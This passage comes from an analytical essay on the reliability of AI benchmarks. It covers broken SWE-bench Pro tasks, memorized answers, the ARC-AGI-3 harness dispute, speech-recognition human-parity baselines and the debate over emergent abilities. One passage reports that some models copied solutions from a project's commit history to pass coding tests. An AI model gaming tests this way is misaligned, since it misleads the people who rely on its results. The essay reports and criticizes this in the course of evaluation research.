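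| Tasks in the test | 500 | 731 public |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that a filter flagged |
| Flawed tasks | 82 | 200 (agents and researcher) or 249 (engineers) |
| Share of the whole test | 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation. The two reviews agreed on the type of flaw in 74% of cases, and "not broken" was never the engineers' most common verdict on a flagged task. That result is a little suspicious, because a filter that flags 39% of a test would normally flag some good tasks too. The engineers formed a view of each task before they saw the filter's analysis, but they knew they were reviewing tasks for flaws.

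Some of Pro's flaws resemble Verified's. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project in which the instructions specify one space but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

Other flaws make tasks too easy, which is how Mythos 5 could score 80.3% on a test with so many broken tasks. It passed about 587 tasks, but the agents counted only 531 sound ones, so at least 56 of the tasks it passed were broken. By the engineers' count, at least 105 were.

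Lax tests explain many of these passes. If a test checks only part of the requested feature, an incomplete solution gets full credit. The agents found this to be the main flaw in about 30 tasks, and the engineers in about 69. Even if Mythos 5 passed all of those tasks, at least 26 of its passes remain unexplained under the agents' count and at least 36 under the engineers'. Unless the reviewers were wrong about these remaining tasks, Mythos 5 must have met the requirements of unfair tests by guesswork or from prior knowledge.

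Models seem to have memorized some answers. Ganhotra notes that in April OpenAI attached a warning about evidence of memorization to GPT-5.5's score on SWE-bench Pro, and that Anthropic added a similar footnote to Claude Opus 4.7's results. Models could also look answers up. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June after finding that some models had copied the solution from the project's commit history, the record of past changes.

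An earlier audit had measured both kinds of grading error. In May 2026 the startup Datacurve took 30 random tasks from Pro, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had an AI judge decide whether the solutions worked. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Pro's tests had rejected correct work 24% of the time and accepted bad work 8.5% of the time. The two figures add up to the overall error rate of about a third, so both appear to be shares of all attempts. If so, Pro understated these models' success by about 15 percentage points on average. Datacurve was promoting a rival test, and the judge was a language model, but the company published its data and the models' full attempts for others to check.

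### Tests written from scratch

That rival test was DeepSWE, which Meta and others later cited in their September announcements. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE's tasks as original work that nobody has submitted to the projects concerned, so there is no public fix to memorize. Its handwritten grading programs check what the software does instead of how the code looks.

DeepSWE spread the models much further apart. GPT-5.5 came first with 70%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 56% and Claude Opus 4.7 with 54%. Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 39% on Pro, solved nothing. VentureBeat suggests that mid-tier models had been doing too well on contaminated tests, but the solutions in DeepSWE are also more than five times as long as Pro's, and a small model could fail for that reason alone. Neither memorized fixes nor a change of setup is a likely explanation for the 14-point gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, because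 Datacurve ran both models in the same harness on tasks with no published solutions.

Other successors grade more than whether the code works. Senior SWE-Bench, from the data company Snorkel AI, reports a "basic" solve rate and a "tasteful" one, which also accounts for design and code quality. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, July 2026) reported that Fable 5 led on tasteful solutions, with 29.1% against 15.9% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 led on basic solutions, with 56.8% against 46.5%. Neither ranking is wrong, but Snorkel based its headline on the tasteful rate.

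None of these tests has become a settled standard. According to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its index in June, then replaced DeepSWE with Cognition's FrontierCode in October.

### Whether the timing suited OpenAI

OpenAI withdrew its endorsement of each test when it was behind on that test. In February, Anthropic led on Verified. On Pro, which OpenAI recommended instead, GPT-5.3 Codex scored 56.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.4%, according to a tally from X that Backlist's *Claude Opus 4.8 scores 58% on DeepSWE Bench, Pass@1* reposted. By June, GPT-5.5 was almost 22 points behind Mythos 5 on Pro, and a month later OpenAI retracted its recommendation.

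By then, a ranking more favorable to OpenAI was available. After Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its Coding Agent Index, OpenAI's programming tool Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73. Claude Code with Fable 5 was first, at 77. LLM Reference's *AA Coding Agent Index* notes that OpenAI cited the index when it launched GPT-5.6.

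But the technical case for leaving both tests does not depend on OpenAI's motives. Anyone can read the Pylint and SymPy tests and see that they reject correct solutions. Artificial Analysis dropped Pro weeks before OpenAI did, and Anthropic had noticed memorization in its own results. OpenAI was also criticizing its own benchmark, and it used GPT-5.2 as its first example of a contaminated model.

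OpenAI seems not to have chosen SWE-bench Pro to look good, since the choice served that purpose badly and OpenAI was slow to change it. In April it published a score of 58.6% for GPT-5.5, the same month Anthropic reported 77.8% for Mythos Preview. OpenAI could have left its score out if it cared only about rankings.

Competition may have influenced which test OpenAI audited and when, even if every finding in the audits is correct. Companies have more reason to examine a test when they do badly on it. Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on the Pro tasks in Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other tests, a gap that would have made any developer suspect the test. If GPT-5.5 had been in first place, OpenAI might have looked less closely or published later. Neither audit's start date is public.

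OpenAI could have answered much of this by publishing its verdicts on individual tasks, so that others could rescore every model on the sound ones. Ganhotra wants benchmark operators to publish such records routinely. Without OpenAI's verdicts, others can only work out rough limits. Mythos 5 passed about 159 more Pro tasks than GPT-5.5. For the two models to be equal on the sound tasks, Mythos 5 would need to have passed at least 159 of the 200 tasks that the agents judged broken, and GPT-5.5 at most 41. A split that extreme is unlikely, so at least some of Anthropic's lead on Pro was probably real.

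OpenAI's endorsement was influential. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, moved its public dashboard to Pro as developers left Verified. The center says in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it reproduced the score OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4, so that result at least was not an artifact of OpenAI's own test runs.

OpenAI had less power to retire a test. Anthropic kept reporting its Verified scores, which continued to rise, and in June it published results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on both Verified and Pro. R&D World's comparison of those models with GPT-5.5 lists OpenAI's Verified score as "NA." An external evaluator could produce the missing score because the tasks are public, but readers of the table cannot tell whether GPT-5.5 would have scored higher or lower than Anthropic's models.

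## ARC-AGI-3: one model, two test setups, two scores

When OpenAI abandoned the SWE-bench tests, it blamed faulty tasks. In July 2026 it criticized ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games run by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, for its test setup rather than its games. OpenAI argued that the foundation's setup, or harness, made its models forget what they had learned. ARC Prize partly agreed and began testing some models with two harnesses. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

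### Games without instructions

A model playing ARC-AGI-3 receives each frame of a simple two-dimensional game as text, along with a list of available actions. It doesn't receive the rules or the goal, so it has to work out both by trying actions. Each public game has six to ten levels.

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones, and developers can practice on them. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a semi-private set, which has 55 games according to posts by the foundation copied in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The set is only semi-private because the games pass through AI companies' servers during a test. The foundation reserves a fully private set for its prize competition.

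ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how 458 members of the public tried the games at a testing center in San Francisco, with one attempt per game. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people finished it, which is what it means by saying that humans can solve 100% of the games. Most attempts failed, and on the public games people finished 145 of 342 attempts (42%).

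The metric rewards efficiency as well as success. If the median person who finished a level needed *h* actions and the model needed *a*, then

level score = (*h* / *a*)², up to a maximum of 115%.

A model that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A model gets nothing for a level it doesn't finish. The final score is an average over levels and games.

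At launch, *h* was the action count of the second-best person, and the maximum was 100%. ARC Prize changed both in April 2026, partly because an unlucky early choice in at least one level could make the best result impossible. The changes added about half a point to scores. A score of 100% no longer strictly means matching the median person on every level, although ARC Prize describes it that way, because very efficient play on one level can now make up for slightly inefficient play on another.

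Because of the squaring, quite different performances can get the same score. A model could score 62.7% by finishing about 63% of the levels as efficiently as the median person, or by finishing all of them with 26% more actions than the median person.

The human baseline is also higher than the average tester's performance, because it includes only people who finished the level. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would score 48%.

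### What the model can remember

Before each action, reasoning models write out long reasoning that users normally don't see. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that ARC Prize's harness discarded this reasoning after every move. The model could still see its earlier moves and the brief notes it had attached to them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part, so the model gradually lost its early moves too.

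ARC Prize calls this its standard harness. It gives every company's model the same minimal interface, without tools such as code execution, and each model selects what to write in its notes. For example, if a model works out on move 30 that stepping on a blue tile rotates the board, it can use this on move 31 only if it wrote it down or can work it out again from the record.

The other harness, the provider adapter, uses memory features that the model's developer offers to all its API customers. For OpenAI's models, it preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. It also uses what OpenAI calls compaction, which replaces older material with a summary when the conversation becomes too long.

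These features can determine whether a model makes progress in a game. In one public game shown by OpenAI, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model at the time, solved all six levels with both features on. It also spent less time thinking before each move, because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch.

Around the time it tested Claude Opus 4.8, ARC Prize also reworded the standard harness's prompt to invite models to carry notes forward. Scores from the first months are therefore not strictly comparable with later ones.

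### From under 1% to 100%

Each new version of ARC-AGI has sent scores back to near zero. OpenAI's o3 had done well on the first version but scored 3% on the second, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 Sol's scores as of July 2026 as 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. A chart that tracked only the newest version would make AI seem to start over with each release.

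The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the third version of the ARC-AGI benchmark in March, when the leading models scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 then reached 1.5%, in a run that cost just over $10,000.

GPT-5.6 Sol set its record of 7.8% on July 9. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model ran at "max," its highest reasoning setting. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) says there was only time to test it at the "high" setting, so it might have done better. All these scores come from the semi-private games and the standard harness.

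OpenAI published its complaint on July 29, five days after Anthropic took the record. It reported that retained reasoning and compaction raised Sol's score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3% at the max setting, while Sol produced a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 had earned its score on the semi-private games. With the official harness, Sol had scored lower on those games (7.8%) than on the public ones (13.3%). If the two features had raised its semi-private score by the same proportion as its public score, it would have reached about 22%, still behind Opus 5.

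In September ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with both harnesses, at six reasoning settings. ARC Prize published the score and cost of every run in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning setting | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
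| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

With the adapter, Astra did better with reasoning switched off than it did with the standard harness and reasoning at max, and it was cheaper to run. On the combinations of game and setting that it solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. Even so, the best run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game plus $5 for each one they finished.

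Oddly, Astra scored only 17.5% in the standard column with a little reasoning but 35.2% with none. ARC Prize ran each setting once, so this could be chance. Judging by OpenAI's explanation of the harness, the gap may also arise because the harness keeps visible text but discards private reasoning. A model that reasons a little would then lose some of its work, which wouldn't happen with reasoning switched off because the model has to work in the visible text.

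GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapter. The standard score rose by almost eight points in two months, but the adapter score had little room to rise because it was already near 100%.

### How much of the jump was the model

Many launch reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The Next Web admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. Companies' launch tables often mix test conditions in this way.

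Most of the apparent jump came from a better model, whichever setup is used to compare the two. With the standard harness and the max setting for both models, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, or 55 points, and the remaining 37 points come from switching harness. With memory features on for both, Sol would start from 38% if its public score is a fair guide, or from about 22% on the rough estimate for the semi-private games. The better model would then account for 60 to 80 points.

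ARC-AGI-3 makes Astra look like a bigger general advance than other tests do. Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its Intelligence Index, the same as Sol, and The Next Web lists several tests on which Astra did worse than its predecessor. Astra might be much better at exploring unfamiliar games, an ability the index hardly covers. OpenAI might also have trained it on similar games, which any company could build after studying the public ones. Comparing harnesses cannot distinguish between these explanations.

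ARC Prize did find signs of skill beyond better memory. With the adapter and the max setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It also invented a compact notation for recording the state of a game and its plans. ARC Prize had expected that even AI models able to finish the games would still need to explore more than people. It called the result a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra had reached artificial general intelligence.

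### What OpenAI revised in September

OpenAI changed several figures in its announcement after publishing it on September 3. Forlini (2026) reported the changes for Fortune in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, after comparing archived copies of the page. The revised figures did not include ARC Prize's two results.

Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) was 4.2% in the first copy, 2% later that afternoon, and then 4.2% again. The FrontierMath score that OpenAI listed for Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, then settled at 83%. GPT-5.6 Sol's result on a cybersecurity test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, which made Astra's improvement look smaller. Two Anthropic scores on a medical test also went up. The Next Web thought most of the changes favored Astra, but some did not.

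The draft OpenAI sent to journalists under embargo gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, but its published post gives 99.9%. These figures match ARC Prize's adapter results for the max and high settings respectively, so OpenAI probably switched to the setting with the best score. The difference hardly matters, because a 1.3-point gap between single runs could easily be chance. But the announced score is the best of six, which readers could learn only from ARC Prize's table.

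OpenAI told Fortune that scores on most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the model version, the harness and the run. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI said that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies state what they changed. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy used the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. They also complained that OpenAI's technical documentation did not give the number of questions in its hallucination test.

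### Claude first, or OpenAI first

The choice of harness also determines which company is ahead. According to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%. A figure of 79% had circulated in November. Both are well above GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%, but the headlines were about OpenAI's 100%.

ARC Prize's results page lists 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but the score almost certainly comes from the adapter. It is far above Claude's standard score, and the page apparently shows each model's best result, since its scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon are the ones Faisal attributes to the adapter.

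| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (inferred) | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

Neither ranking is very secure. With the adapter, OpenAI leads Anthropic by 2.3 points, equivalent to little more than one of the 55 games. The 11-point lead with the standard harness is more convincing, but it comes from one run of each model. If every game were either won or lost, a score of about 75% on 55 games would have a standard error of almost 6 points. The real uncertainty in the comparison is probably smaller, because both models played the same games.

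The adapter scores are close to saturation only eight months after the benchmark came out, while the standard harness scores still clearly separate the three models. Testers who want to compare the models therefore have a practical reason to keep the standard harness, even if customers never use a model that way.

### Which setup is fair

ARC Prize designed the standard harness so that differences in score would come from the models. It also thinks deciding what to remember is part of the ability it wants to test. In its view, a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games using only its own visible notes.

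It had good reason to distrust special harnesses. Its paper on the benchmark describes a harness from researchers at Duke University that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness's designers had worked with a few of the public games, and the benefit did not carry over to all the others. A leaderboard open to such harnesses would partly measure how much work people had put into tailoring them to the test.

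OpenAI trains its models to use retained reasoning and compaction, and includes both features in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. It did not build them for ARC-AGI-3. The adapter score is therefore more informative for someone choosing between products. The Next Web objects that the 99.9% belongs to an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model. That objection is fair for customers who connect the model to their own software without these features, but people who use ChatGPT or Codex get both features along with the model.

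ARC Prize tries to give humans and AI models the same test, but OpenAI also has a point that the human testers could remember their thoughts from one move to the next, which the model can't do under the standard harness. That harness does let the model keep written notes, though, and the human testers had no scratch pad. Neither harness therefore reproduces the conditions of the human test exactly.

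A shared interface can also suit one company's models better than another's. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of connection that lacked features Claude's connection already had. The differences in the table are consistent with an interface that favors Claude, since Claude loses least with the standard harness and Gemini loses most. But Claude might also lose less because it writes more useful notes, a skill ARC Prize wants to measure, and we can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

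In July, scores from the standard harness greatly understated what Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 could do, as they did for OpenAI's model. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test of Opus 5 in a general-purpose toolkit for building AI agents. The model's official score was 30.2%. The Next Web mentions that Opus 5 also cleared every level with a harness by Nvidia. Outsiders normally have access only to the public games, so these results are probably not directly comparable with the official one. Still, different games are unlikely to explain a gap of 70 points.

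Much smaller models can also do well when they can store what they learn. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built a system around a free Chinese model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, compressed to run on a single graphics card without internet access. The system wrote confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files it could consult throughout a game. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's competition. That is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score, although the competition uses different games. The system could also run code, and Frieder used further training in one of his submissions. He concludes that no single component explains the performance.

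ARC Prize's position shifted during the dispute. In July it defended the standard approach as the basis for fair comparisons. Its co-founder François Chollet then wrote, in a reply quoted by The Decoder, that general-purpose settings were acceptable if any customer could use them, but that harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format were not. He conceded that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue," but thought this tolerable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

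By September, ARC Prize was describing the standard harness as a way to compare models under the same conditions, and the adapter as a way to measure how well a model does with the memory system its developer designed. It promised to publish both results with clear labels, much as the hardware benchmark MLPerf keeps separate divisions for standardized and customized entries. This is a good solution, but the November results page lists Opus 5's standard score of 30.16% and GPT-6's adapter score of 99.95% in the same column without labeling either.

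### ARC Prize's donors and rules

ARC Prize takes money from the industry it tests. When it announced its verification program, ARC Prize welcomed five AI laboratories as sponsors of ARC-AGI-3. The laboratories paid for more and better games, technical infrastructure and wider access for researchers. ARC Prize also accepts free computing and API credits from companies.

ARC Prize has stronger safeguards than FrontierMath had at first. According to its *Official Testing Policy*, the foundation publicly names its donors and gives none of them privileged access to the hidden games or any say over what it tests or when it publishes. Staff and board members with an interest in a company must stay out of decisions about that company's models. If ARC Prize tests a model before release, it publishes the result within 30 days of the release.

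Companies still receive the semi-private games when their models play them. ARC Prize requires them to agree not to retain the data, but it acknowledges that some information may leak over time. To detect leaks, it watches for changes in the gap between public and semi-private scores. It normally expects models to do better on the semi-private games, because the public ones are harder. In July, Sol scored 5.5 points higher on the public games. That could mean its training had included those games or similar ones, but with so few games it could also be chance. ARC Prize treats the two scores as consistent if they are within 15 points, so the check would miss a modest advantage.

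A panel of academics reviews the testing policy and methods. When ARC Prize announced the panel, it said the members would audit its testing process. The current policy describes their role as a high-level review that does not include checking every result.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5. The results page now has scores for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on the two older versions of ARC-AGI, but none on ARC-AGI-3, so Anthropic's newest model had no official ARC-AGI-3 score when OpenAI launched Astra.

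ARC Prize has been less strict about its spending limit. Its policy caps every semi-private run at $10,000, and the July version of its *Leaderboard* showed only systems that cost less than that. All 12 Astra runs cost more. The cheapest was $17,332, and together they came to about $360,000 at list prices.

This could affect comparisons between models. After Opus 4.8 went slightly over the limit, ARC Prize announced a hard maximum on the cost of each game. If Sol and Opus 5 played under that maximum and Astra did not, some of Astra's 55-point gain with the standard harness came from a larger budget. A larger budget would matter less for the adapter result, because Astra did about equally well at every setting and its cheapest run still scored 98.6%.

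## Scoring rules that change the result without changing the model

A different harness changed how GPT-6 Astra played ARC-AGI-3, but a scoring rule can change the result even when the model's output stays the same. Microsoft and IBM each designed the human baseline they announced, and they disagreed about whether a computer could transcribe phone calls as well as people because they measured human error differently. Other scoring rules affect whether language models seem to gain abilities suddenly, and whether a cautious model ranks above one that guesses. In those two cases, researchers mostly used rules that were already standard.

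### Human parity in speech recognition

In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its software recognized the words in a conversation as well as a person does, which Xuedong Huang, its chief speech scientist, called "human parity." The test was Switchboard, a set of recorded phone calls between strangers. It is scored by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words in a transcript divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. Microsoft's system had an error rate of 5.9%, about the same as that of the professional transcribers the company tested.

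Researchers had long cited a human transcription error rate of 4%, but that figure came from a "personal communication" with no supporting data. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) describes how Microsoft measured the human error rate itself. A commercial vendor already transcribed recordings for the company every week, and the team added the test calls to one week's batch without comment. One person transcribed each recording from scratch, and a second listened to it and corrected the transcript. They heard short clips of one speaker at a time, as the machine did. Their error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, a harder set of calls between friends and relatives. In the revised version of the paper, the machine scored 5.8% and 11.0%. The Switchboard calls contain about 21,400 words, so the machine's lead there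 was about 21 words, far too few to be statistically significant.

A human error rate of 5.9% seemed high to IBM's researchers, so Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) had the transcription company Appen repeat the measurement more carefully for *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*. Appen picked transcribers with good records and taught them the conventions behind the reference transcripts. Three of them transcribed the calls independently, and a fourth, senior transcriber checked their work. IBM used the best of the three results, which was 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome.

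| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Appen transcriber 1, before and after checking | 6.1%, 5.6% | 8.7%, 7.8% |
| Appen transcriber 2, before and after checking | 5.3%, 5.1% | 6.9%, 6.8% |
| Appen transcriber 3, before and after checking | 5.7%, 5.2% | 8.0%, 7.6% |
| Microsoft's system (2016) | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's system (2017) | 5.5% | 10.3% |

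In March 2017, IBM announced a record word error rate of 5.5% for its own system and put human parity at 5.1%, which no system had reached (IBM, 2017). Microsoft's system had been rated slightly better than people, but against IBM's figure it made about 150 more word errors than they did, although its transcripts hadn't changed.

IBM's figure also depends on choices. It uses the best of three people, picked by their scores on the test itself, which makes human performance look better than it usually is. A company gains in much the same way by publishing the best of several private variants on Arena. The three people averaged 5.7% before checking and 5.3% after. IBM's system would have beaten the 5.7% average, so IBM could have claimed parity by using that as its baseline. It chose a stricter baseline, which also undercut a competitor's claim to the milestone.

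On Switchboard, then, the answer depended on how carefully the transcribers worked. On CallHome, Microsoft's claim looks much weaker, because even Appen's worst unchecked transcript had fewer errors than either machine. Stolcke and Droppo, who worked on Microsoft's system, suggest a reason in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017). They note that Appen's transcribers could listen to the entire conversation, which helps with unfamiliar words and ways of speaking, while Microsoft's had only the clips. They acknowledge that working from clips deprived people of a potential advantage over the machine.

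Microsoft therefore chose a baseline that was easier to beat, but there is little sign that it rigged the comparison. The transcribers didn't know about the test, and the team published its method and offered the human transcripts to other researchers. The team also adjusted the human transcripts by trial and error to remove formatting differences, which Stolcke and Droppo call "cheating" in the transcribers' favor. Ordinary professional work is the right comparison for a business deciding whether to replace its transcription service, but Microsoft's announcement compared the machine more broadly with "a person."

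*The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) reports that Microsoft's system had also reached 5.1% by August 2017. Microsoft acknowledged the stricter human figure when it announced the result. The company had improved its models and kept the same test and metric, so the fall from 5.8% to 5.1% was real progress regardless of which human baseline is used. Xiong and colleagues concluded that human performance is a range that depends on effort.

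The reference transcripts also contained errors. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, rescored the saved output of a later IBM system, which had a published error rate of 4.3%. They had a linguist correct the references, and they stopped counting hesitations and murmurs such as "uh-huh." Most of the corrections undid an automatic step that had expanded every contraction, such as "I'm" to "I am." The error rate fell to 2.3%, mostly because of the corrected references.

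Under the new rules, the two best commercial transcription services in the study had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8%, about twice the machine's. The comparison is not entirely even, because IBM's researchers had tuned their system on the test set and could give it calls already cut into utterances. But the linguist who corrected the references had consulted the human services' transcripts and none of the machines', which should have favored the people if it favored either side.

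Wording can also affect how large a gap seems, as a more recent comparison shows. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) reports an error rate of 5.14% for automatic transcription. When two people transcribed the same clips, their transcripts differed by 2.57%. The researchers call the gap "modest," and it is about 2.6 words in a hundred, but it also means that the machine differed from a person twice as often as another person did.

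### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In 2022 many researchers came to believe that language models gain some abilities abruptly as they grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones could not have predicted it. Three-digit addition is a common example. In figures collected in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a model with 6 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If dangerous abilities arrive the same way, tests on small models will not predict them.

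The next year, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule produces many of these jumps. Suppose an answer has *L* tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if every token is right, so the probabilities multiply:

P(full credit) = *p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*ᴸ.

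A partial-credit rule could instead count the wrong tokens, which on average number *L*(1 − *p*). That count falls in a straight line as *p* rises, but *p*ᴸ stays near zero for a long time and then shoots up. For an answer of ten tokens:

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 10.7% |
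| 0.90 | 1 | 34.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90.4% |

Raising *p* from 0.50 to 0.70 removes two errors per answer but barely changes the exact-match score, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 removes less than one error per answer and increases the score from 35% to 90%.

To connect this with model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts each token, falls smoothly as the number of parameters *N* grows:

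loss = (*N*/*c*)^*α*, with *α* below zero, and *p* = e^(−loss).

For an answer *L* tokens long, the exact-match score is e^(−*L* × loss), where the loss is per token. The score stays close to zero until the loss has fallen to roughly 1/*L*, so the ability to produce longer answers seems to "emerge" later and in larger models.

The addition figures fit this explanation fairly well. If each sum has three digits and the model's errors are independent, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% imply that the models got about 22%, 43% and 93% of the digits right. For each doubling in model size, the exact-match score rose three times as fast between the second and third models as between the first and second, while the implied accuracy per digit rose more slowly. The acceleration therefore comes from the metric, although the largest model is still far better at addition.

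Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models of different sizes. They collected the models' answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems, and scored the same answers in two ways. Under exact match, scores jumped sharply with model size for answers of four or five digits. Under token edit distance, the number of tokens that must change to correct an answer, performance improved steadily. They also generated more test problems, and found that small models that had seemed to score zero were occasionally right.

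They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. If the jumps came from the models, they should appear under most reasonable metrics. But at most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any, and two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the abilities that other researchers had labeled emergent. Those two were exact match and the usual multiple-choice grade, which gives one point if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option and zero otherwise. When the team instead graded Google's LaMDA models by the probability they gave to the correct option, the jumps the team had examined disappeared.

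Finally, the team used a metric with a sharp threshold to make vision models appear to gain abilities suddenly. Nobody had reported such jumps in these models before.

One objection is that partial credit can measure the wrong thing. Jason Wei, first author of the 2022 paper, has argued that in arithmetic only the right answer matters, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*. Berti and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724. Only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that on a word-unscrambling task, token edit distance improved steadily before leveling off and correlated poorly with exact match. A developer could not have used that smooth curve to predict when the model would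 start solving the problems.

Berti and colleagues also think Schaeffer's team set the threshold too high. The team counted a BIG-Bench result as a jump only if the total improvement was more than 100 times the typical step between model sizes. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have a ratio of only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump.

The more serious objection is that some jumps remain under smooth metrics. Wei and colleagues had already found a few, in tasks such as modular arithmetic and translation into a phonetic alphabet. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training and tested them on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam. Scores rose sharply once the loss fell below a certain level, whether measured by accuracy or by the probability of the correct answer. Multiplying probabilities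 over a long answer cannot explain the change, because a multiple-choice answer is a single step.

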